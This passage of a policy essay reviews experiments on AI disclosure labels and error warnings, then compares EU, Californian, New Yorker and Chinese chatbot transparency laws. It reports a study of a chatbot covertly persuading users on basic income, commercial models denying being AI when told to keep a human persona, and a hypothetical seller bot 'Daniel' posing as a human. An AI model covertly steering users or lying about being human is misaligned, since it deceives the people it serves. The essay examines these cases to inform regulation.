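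An intent notice would do little for the clerk's problem, mainly because most factual errors are unintentional. Nobody instructed Maya to say 30 days instead of 45, so even if her operator disclosed all her instructions, the clerk would still have no reason to check the contract. A notice would help more with a chatbot instructed to recommend its owner's products, because the clerk could then discount its recommendations.

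### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Another experiment might seem to suggest that openness makes an AI more persuasive. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. The voters used the service for four weeks before the experiment began.

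For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified version. At the end, some of the unmodified group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

The researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% range −1.6 to 3.7). One open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On the full three-question scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but about a tenth the size of the open one.

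Participants knew they were using an AI in both cases, and the study did not compare people who saw a notice with people who did not, so it is not a test of disclosure. The open conversation was "open" in that the chatbot argued its case directly, but participants saw no banner about its instructions.

The two groups also received very different amounts of argument. The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When the subject came up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open chat. Participants in the open chat also answered the questions straight afterwards, while the covert chatbot's users might have last read about basic income weeks earlier. The difference between 1 and 21 points therefore mostly reflects how rarely and briefly the covert chatbot discussed basic income.

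The experiment shows that people can recognise a persuasion attempt and still change their minds. Participants rated the open chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that discussed autumn, but it still changed their views a great deal. Similarly, the chatbot in the UK experiment kept about half of its influence despite the intent notice.

People also noticed covert persuasion to some extent. Velez and colleagues found that people who used the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much as users of the other versions did.

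A real test of disclosure in this setting would give a random half of the covert group a notice about the chatbot's instructions. But the covert effect is so small that researchers would need more than 20,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting that a notice had halved it, according to a rough calculation from the published standard error. Short experiments with a strong persuader, such as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, are more practical for comparing notices, though they exaggerate how much persuasion people encounter in ordinary use.

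### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

None of the three label experiments included planted factual errors for participants to catch. Gallegos and colleagues removed errors from their messages, and the personal conflicts in another experiment often have no correct answer. In the UK experiment, an automated check found 12,681 factual claims in the chatbot's messages, but the researchers measured support for policies and did not ask participants whether any of the claims were true. The three experiments therefore can't show whether an AI label would help the clerk notice a wrong payment date.

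A notice that mentions mistakes is more relevant to that problem. Blanchard and colleagues included two trials of such notices in their review.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the more encouraging study. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly good or bad, and could change their answer. For about a quarter of them, the advice ended with a sentence in the chatbot's own voice that began "Remember to verify this information".

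The table covers the logic questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% |

With the disclaimer, people followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the correct advice. By a rough calculation, d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, rose from about 0.3 to 0.7. A warning should produce this kind of improvement, but an AI label alone has not been shown to do so.

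The result for the jars was weaker. People counted as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the disclaimer lowered acceptance of bad advice from 61% to 53% and of good advice from 80% to 74%. Neither change was significant, and they look more like general caution than better judgment.

The difference may arise because people can check a logical argument by rereading it, but can't check a count of jellybeans in a photograph. The researchers had asked everyone not to use outside sources. If this explanation is right, a reminder to verify should work best where verifying is easy, such as when a clerk has the contract available.

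The result still needs repeating. Each group had only about 100 people, who answered just two logic questions, and the improvement in the ratio of good to bad reliance was only just significant (p = .04). Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons for the disclaimer alone, so one such result could easily be due to chance. They also expect people to learn to ignore the disclaimer if it appears under every answer.

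In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested a common commercial warning. In each of three cases, 186 medical students chose between two diagnoses, then saw an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The students rarely followed the advice anyway, so a warning could do little to reduce how often they did. The 95% range for the odds ratio, 0.46 to 2.59, also includes both a rough halving of the odds of switching and more than a doubling. And Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not accepting a false answer. The trial shows that the warning made no obvious difference to sceptical users facing ambiguous questions, but not how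 the same warning would affect someone about to accept a false answer.

Longer warnings may reduce trust more. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards that described the risks of using AI for health information. Some of the 500 participants also read how language models produce those risks. The cards lowered general trust by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more when they described risks specific to health.

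However, people who had read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on an AI. The cards went with higher confidence among participants who knew more about AI, and lower confidence among those who enjoyed analytical thinking less. Participants still preferred AI to a web search for emotional companionship, whatever they had read. Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept or reject an answer, so their study doesn't show whether the cards reduce errors. Confidence isn't a good substitute for measuring errors, because someone can feel sure about when to trust an AI and be wrong.

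### Labels and personas together

A label might matter more for Maya than for a chatbot without a name or a face. If her portrait and friendly manner let the clerk forget that she is software, a notice could remind them. But if the persona works in another way, such as by making it feel rude to double-check, the clerk could read the notice, believe it and still not open the contract.

To find out whether a human persona still makes people accept false claims when the chatbot is labelled as AI, an experiment has to vary the persona and the label separately. Xu and colleagues came close with their calls to truck drivers, some of which combined an AI disclosure with human-sounding speech, but they measured whether drivers responded to genuine offers of work. Boissin and colleagues combined two labels with two writing styles and detected no effect of either, but their chatbot was correcting people's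 false beliefs.

*Beyond the Assigned Label* (Ebrahimi, Weisker et al., 2026) used a similar design for a mental health chatbot, varying both the disclosure label and whether the chatbot gave advice in an empathetic or a rational style. With 187 participants, each combination would have had fewer than 50 people, too few to detect a moderate difference in the label's effect between the two styles. The study also concerns how people experienced the chatbot, not whether they caught its mistakes.

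No published experiment seems to have varied both a persona and an AI label on a chatbot that gives some false answers. Existing trials of labels therefore don't show whether adding "Maya is an AI" beneath a chatbot's portrait would undo any effect the portrait has on whether users check its answers.

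## What disclosure laws require and what they can achieve

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required most chatbots to identify themselves as AI. California and New York have narrower laws. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the EU notice should prevent deception and help people make informed decisions about a system's outputs, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. The label trials give little reason to expect that a notice will reduce reliance among people who already know they are using an AI.

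### What triggers each law

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires the provider of an AI system to design it so that people learn they are interacting with an AI no later than their first interaction with it. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and offers it under its own name. A company that builds a chatbot for its own use also counts. The duty does not apply if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. It also does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public can use them to report offences.

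The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, did not delay this duty. It gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, which is a separate requirement.

The Act does not specify how often a chatbot must repeat the notice. In its guidelines, the European Commission considers one prominent notice before the first interaction enough in most cases, but expects periodic reminders in riskier ones, such as health or financial advice, AI companions and systems that children use. A chatbot must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about that. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the chatbot an "assistant" counts as a notice. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

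California's 2019 bot law, Senate Bill 1001, applies to anyone who uses a bot to communicate online with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. They must also intend to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is protected from liability. The law does not apply to people who conceal a bot's nature for other reasons.

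The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a general chatbot might qualify even if nobody markets it as a companion. The operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it is human, but the law does not say when or how often. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the user is talking to an AI. At least every three hours of a continuing conversation, it must also remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

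An earlier version of the bill would have required a notice to every user at the start and at least every three hours afterwards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An analysis for the California Legislature reports that late amendments removed the repeated notices for users not known to be minors and limited the general notice to cases where people would be misled. The amendments also replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters.

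The notice duties in SB 243 have no delayed start, so under California's usual rule they have applied since January 2026. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, from the privacy organisation EPIC, gives July 2027 as the law's effective date, but the statute attaches that date only to annual reports about suicide prevention.

New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users of any age that they are not communicating with a human, whether or not anyone would be misled. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours as the interaction continues. The law covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and discussing personal matters.

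| Law | Who must disclose | When | Main exceptions | Maximum penalty or damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | By the first interaction | Obvious cases; authorised crime-fighting systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California, 2019 bot law | Anyone using a bot online to deceive people about a sale or vote | No fixed time; disclosure is a defence | Bots used without that intent | No penalty of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under general unfair-competition law |
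| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | If users would be misled; always for known minors, with reminders every three hours | Customer service, business operations, some games and smart speakers | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York, companion law | Operators of AI companions | At the start, then every three hours | Customer service; internal business use | $15,000 per day |

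The EU and SB 243 treat doubtful cases in opposite ways. An EU provider must disclose unless it can show that the system's nature is obvious, and the European Commission wants that exception kept for cases where there is "almost no doubt left". Under SB 243, operators must tell adults only if a reasonable person would be misled. The difference may be smaller in practice. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that SB 243 does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to disclose anyway because users can sue. If companies follow that advice, many Californians who already know they are talking to an AI will also see notices.

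### Who would punish a missing notice?

For large companies, the maximum EU fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while one with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000.

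National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the EU's AI Office is responsible only if one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority would normally be responsible for a bank's chatbot that runs on another company's model.

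Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for setting up these authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states. According to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, by 17 June nine countries had named both of the authorities the Act requires, 12 had partly done so and six had named neither. Anyone can complain about a missing notice, but in some countries it may not have been clear whom to complain to when the duty began. The duty has applied for only four months, and no fine for breaking it seems to have been made public.

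The American laws rely on different enforcers. New York's attorney general can sue operators of AI companions. SB 243 lets users sue, but only if the violation has injured them. An adult who knew that a companion was software might struggle to show that a missing notice harmed her. California's 2019 law gives users no right to sue, so it depends on the state to bring cases, and it has produced no well-known ones.

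### A bot that poses as a human seller

Suppose a travel company's bot contacts customers as "Daniel", mentions his ten years in the business and sells them insurance. In the EU, the provider must make sure customers know Daniel is an AI by the time it first addresses them. The European Commission also expects reminders in areas where it sees a greater risk of misleading people, including insurance. If a customer asks whether Daniel is a real person, the bot must answer truthfully. The commercial models in the romance-scam study never did so when instructed to keep up a human persona.

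If the travel company created Daniel by modifying another company's system and put it into service under its own name, the Commission would treat the travel company as a provider with its own duty to disclose. If it used the system unmodified, the duty would stay with the original provider, who must keep people informed however customers deploy the product. Providers therefore have a reason to build systems that refuse to deny being an AI, even if a customer instructs them to.

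California's 2019 law was written for cases like Daniel's, but it leaves the company two defences. First, the state has to show that the company intended to deceive people about both the sender and the content of the message. If Daniel describes the insurance accurately, the company could argue that it deceived no one about the content. The state could reply that Daniel's claim to ten years in the business is also content, and is false. Second, the law covers only bots that communicate online. The chatbot in Luo and colleagues' study sold financial products by telephone, so it would probably fall outside the law. SB 243 and New York's law don't apply to Daniel either, because they cover companion chatbots and he is not one.

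A notice would tell Daniel's customers something they did not know and might act on. In Luo and colleagues' study, disclosing the chatbot cut purchases by 80%, which means that hiding it multiplied sales by five. Sellers therefore have a strong incentive to break the rule, and the rule will do little without inspections and fines. Outright fraudsters will ignore it anyway, and it can reach them only through the companies whose systems they use.

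### A customer chatbot with a human name

Now suppose Maya works on an airline's help page, with her portrait beside the chat window. The EU duty still applies. The European Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that cannot rely on the "obvious" exception, and says that a human profile picture, for example, can make it less obvious that a system is an AI. It adds that people can know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. The airline could keep the name and portrait as long as it also showed a clear notice, such as "You are interacting with an AI system".

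None of the three American laws would normally require that notice. SB 243 and New York's law exclude customer service, and the 2019 law would apply only if the airline were using Maya to deceive people into buying something.

If Maya's customers are as aware as the participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a notice on her page would tell about two in every 100 something they didn't know. The share may be higher on real help pages, where software and staff can take turns in the same chat. For such mixed services, the Commission wants disclosure for the specific replies that an AI generates, unless a human has properly reviewed and sent them. A notice is more useful when Maya takes over from a human colleague than at the top of a page where a chatbot has always answered.

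A customer who reads the label still cannot tell whether Maya has described the refund policy correctly. Liability like that the Canadian tribunal imposed on Air Canada addresses this problem more directly, because it gives a company a financial reason to correct the answers, whether or not customers notice the label.

### An agent whose colleagues know what it is

In the original example, Maya is a "finance colleague" inside a company and the clerk knows that she is software. The European Commission says no notice is necessary in almost exactly this case, where an internal assistant serves staff who have had proper training and know that they are using an AI. The exception depends on that training, so a company that adds Maya to the staff directory and tells new employees nothing about her could not safely rely on the exception.

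ALEX-3 might also fall outside the duty because Article 50(1) covers only direct interaction, and the managers never exchanged messages with it. The Commission's examples of systems outside the rule include decision-support software whose users see the output but cannot interact with the system. Yet under the guidelines, AI agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as when reporting results or asking for authorisation. A company whose managers could give orders to a real ALEX-3 would have to work out which passage applied. The obvious-case exception would probably remove the duty anyway, since the managers know that ALEX-3 is an AI.

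When Maya emails someone outside the company, however, such as the supplier about the invoice, she must disclose that she is an AI and name the company she is acting for. The supplier might learn both facts from the notice. Knowing the company's name helps if something goes wrong, because the supplier then knows who is responsible for what Maya agrees to. Evan Ratliff's AI co-founders would need to give a similar notice when emailing people in the EU.

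| Situation | EU | California, 2019 law | SB 243 and New York | What a notice would tell people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel, who poses as a human seller | Duty applies | Applies online if the company intends to deceive people about the content | Do not apply | That the seller is not a person, which can change the decision to buy |
| Maya on a help page | Duty applies | Normally does not apply | Do not apply | Little, except to the few who are mistaken or when a chat changes hands |
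| Maya inside a company, with trained staff | Exempt as obvious | Does not apply | Do not apply | Nothing new |
| Maya writing to a supplier | Duty applies | Normally does not apply | Do not apply | That the writer is an AI, and whom it acts for |

The third row of the table covers the clerk who might pay an invoice 15 days early. The laws in the table do not require anyone to warn her, and the notice they require for other people would not help her. Making a named human accountable for Maya's mistakes is a more relevant remedy, but it is untested.

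### The case for requiring a notice anyway

Most users of openly artificial chatbots gain nothing from a notice, but a disclosure rule also has to cover everyone else. If 2% of an airline's million customers think its chatbot Maya is a person, one sentence can correct a false belief held by 20,000 people. Without a rule, that share would grow, because sellers earn more when they hide a bot, and honest companies would lose business to those that hid theirs. Awareness may be high in recent experiments partly because chatbots have usually identified themselves.

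A false identity can also make a chatbot more persuasive, as it probably did in Ballot and colleagues' experiment. If this holds for false claims, banning false identities would prevent some of the harm without anyone having to prove that a particular claim was false.

Another argument for disclosure rules is that breaches are easier to prove. An inspector can open a chat window and see whether a notice is there. To win a case for misleading advice, an authority may have to prove what the chatbot said, that it was wrong and that it influenced a purchase. California's 2019 law is much harder to enforce because it requires evidence of intent. The EU's requirement that agents say whom they act for also makes other laws easier to enforce, because a supplier can't complain about an agent's broken promise without knowing whom the agent represents.

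The argument from rights does not depend on disclosure changing what people believe or do. The European Commission includes personal autonomy and human dignity among the values the notices protect. Someone who describes a miscarriage to a telephone service may want to know whether a person is listening, even if the advice would be the same and she would follow it either way. An experiment that measured only whether she followed the advice would show no benefit from the notice. Yin and colleagues found that people feel less heard when they believe a reply comes from an AI, which suggests that many people care who is listening.

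These notices seem to do little harm when people already know they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's AI label barely changed their chatbot's influence, so a similar label should not make a chatbot's accurate advice much less persuasive. The notices do more harm when people do not know, as in Luo and colleagues' sales calls, where disclosure may have led some customers to miss a product that would have suited them. A defender of the rule can answer that a company is not entitled to benefits it can get only by deceiving people, and that customers may reasonably prefer to buy from a human.

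This case is strong for Daniel and fairly strong for Maya on the help page. It gives no reason to show a notice to trained staff, which is consistent with the EU's exception for obvious cases.

### False reassurance

The main objection is that a notice can satisfy the law without serving its stated purpose. The EU wants people to avoid overreliance, but Article 50(1) requires providers to disclose only that the system is artificial. They do not have to say how often the system is wrong, what it is bad at or what its operator has told it to achieve. The basic duty does not cover the information that did change people's behaviour in experiments, such as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice of the chatbot's instructions or Bo and colleagues' reminder to verify.

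A company can also comply while keeping every feature that might encourage deference, such as Maya's portrait, title and friendly manner. Customers might even check Maya's answers less if they assume an official-looking notice means the system has passed some kind of inspection. This is a conjecture, since no trial in the earlier sections compared a notice presented as a legal requirement with an ordinary one, but it would be easy to test.

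Labels also change what people infer about accounts without one. Suppose that half of 100 accounts on a marketplace are bots and no law requires disclosure. A careful buyer treats each account as equally likely to be a bot or a person. A new law then leads the operators of 40 bots to label them. Only ten of the 60 unlabelled accounts are bots, so the buyer is now right to think that an unlabelled account is probably human. Buyers are better informed on average, but they now suspect the ten unlabelled bots less than before, and those bots belong to people willing to break the law. Better enforcement reduces this problem, which is another reason why the late appointment of national authorities matters.

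Critics also worry that notices take the place of stronger rules. The history of SB 243 gives this some support, because the final law kept a version of the notice but not the outside audits. Trade groups including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had opposed an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. But a year later the same legislature added rules about what chatbots do, so the notice did not prevent stronger rules, at least in California. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that a law signed on 10 September 2026 limits how long minors may talk to chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law.

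Another complaint is that the notices duplicate existing law. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper on the CCIA's website, set out to identify overlaps between Article 50 and other legislation. There is some overlap with EU consumer law, which already bans misleading statements about a product's main characteristics. The European Commission says that a service's use of AI may be a characteristic that a seller must disclose before a contract is made, even when the AI's nature is obvious. But those rules concern traders and consumers, so they would not cover the supplier who receives Maya's email or a person talking to a bot that isn't selling anything.

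The objections suggest limits on what the notice can achieve, but none of them shows that people would be better off not knowing they are talking to an AI. They do count against describing Article 50(1) as a protection against overreliance. To get people to accept fewer false answers, legislators would need to require something else, such as a link to the contract beside each answer about payment terms, or liability for what the chatbot says.

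### Do repeated reminders help or hurt?

New York and California both set a three-hour interval for reminders, but the notices users see differ greatly by state and age. Suppose three people each talk to an openly artificial companion for seven hours in one day. An adult in New York sees a notice at the start and again after three and six hours. A 15-year-old in California gets a disclosure and two reminders if the operator knows her age. An adult in California may see no notice, because the companion would not mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human.

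The three-hour limit is aimed at very long sessions, so it can miss heavy use spread across shorter ones. If each evening counts as a separate interaction, a teenager who talks to the companion for two hours every evening would spend about 60 hours with it in a month without receiving a reminder to take a break.

In a 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that mandatory reminders that a chatbot is not human could harm some of the people they are meant to protect. Users of companion chatbots generally know that they are talking to software, but this does not prevent them from becoming attached to it. Some confide in a chatbot because no person will judge them. Reminding someone who is isolated and in distress that their only listener is not human could deepen the loneliness that led them to the app.

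The argument is plausible, and it fits the finding that an AI label makes people feel less heard. But it rests on reasoning and research about how people use AI companions, and no published trial seems to have measured whether reminders increase distress. How a person reacts to one label on one reply is also a poor guide to how they will react to the hundredth reminder, which they may not read at all. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", the tendency to stop noticing a repeated notice, and asks providers to suit disclosures to the context.

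Defenders of reminders reply that children may be less sure than adults about what a companion is, and California now reserves its reminders for children. They also argue that a pause after three hours could be useful even if repeating that the chatbot is an AI is not, and that some users may forget this over months of affectionate conversation. The EU guidelines could reach those users without a timer, since they require disclosure whenever a person asks about the system's nature or is likely to be confused about it. Lonely adults who understand what they are talking to would then see the disclosure less often. This only works if the system can recognise confusion, and it would miss users who are mistaken but never show it.

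SB 243 combines the reminder to take a break with the reminder that the chatbot is not human, so if teenagers' behaviour changes under the law, either reminder could be the cause. A trial could separate their effects by randomly assigning users to one message, the other, both or neither, and measuring distress and loneliness as well as time spent in the app. It would need a plan for helping participants in crisis. It would also need to include isolated users and report their results separately, because an average across everyone could hide harm to the small group that the critics are worried about.

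### Rules about the persona itself

Legislators can also restrict the persona instead of requiring a notice. California did this for medical titles with Assembly Bill 489, which has applied since January 2026. State law already barred people from using terms that falsely imply a health-care licence. The bill extends that ban to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers both a system's advertising and the way it works. It also bars an AI from implying that a licensed human is providing its advice. The state boards that license health professionals can enforce the law, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

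Under this law, a health company could still call its chatbot Maya and give it a kind manner, but calling it "Nurse Maya" would be a serious legal risk. The rule is still needed when a chatbot is labeled as AI, because a patient may know that Nurse Maya is software and still take the title as a sign that someone qualified has approved its advice.

The law therefore covers medical titles, which might matter more than a name. A medical title is a direct claim of competence, whereas the persona Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested did not make their chatbot seem more competent. The experiments that presented ChatGPT as an expert and ALEX-3 as an employee give only thin and mixed evidence on titles. Neither used a medical title, so neither tested whether one would make patients accept wrong medical advice.

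Researchers could easily test whether presenting a chatbot as a nurse makes people accept more wrong answers. They could give two groups the same set of right and wrong medical answers, call the chatbot a nurse for only one group, and count how many answers of each kind people accepted. No such study of the law's effect seems to exist yet. The ban has a justification without one, because the title is a false claim about qualifications whether or not people act on it, and the same rule applies to human impostors.

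China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed to regulate much more of the persona. In December 2025 it published draft rules for services that simulate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Providers would have to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI and remind them again when they show signs of dependence. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. These parts of the draft resemble the American laws, except that the reminder interval is shorter.

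The draft also restricts the persona itself. Providers could not design services with the goal of replacing users' social contacts or making users dependent. Services for older people could not imitate their relatives, even if clearly labeled as AI. An elderly widow could know that the voice on her tablet belongs to a program and still send money because it sounds like her son, so banning the imitation would protect her in a way that a notice might not. The ban would also stop her from using such a voice for comfort, which she might want and understand. The regulator opened the draft to public comment, so the details of the binding version may differ. No published evaluation seems to show how such rules affect users.

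California's ban is much easier to apply than China's broader restrictions. A licensing board can search an app for the word "nurse", but deciding whether a company designed a companion to make people dependent means examining the company's intentions and its users' behaviour. California's ban also allows features such as a name, a picture and a friendly tone, which several large experiments found to have little or no average effect. If later trials show that one of these makes people accept more false answers, legislators could add it to the ban. Current evidence supports banning false credentials more clearly than banning Maya's portrait.
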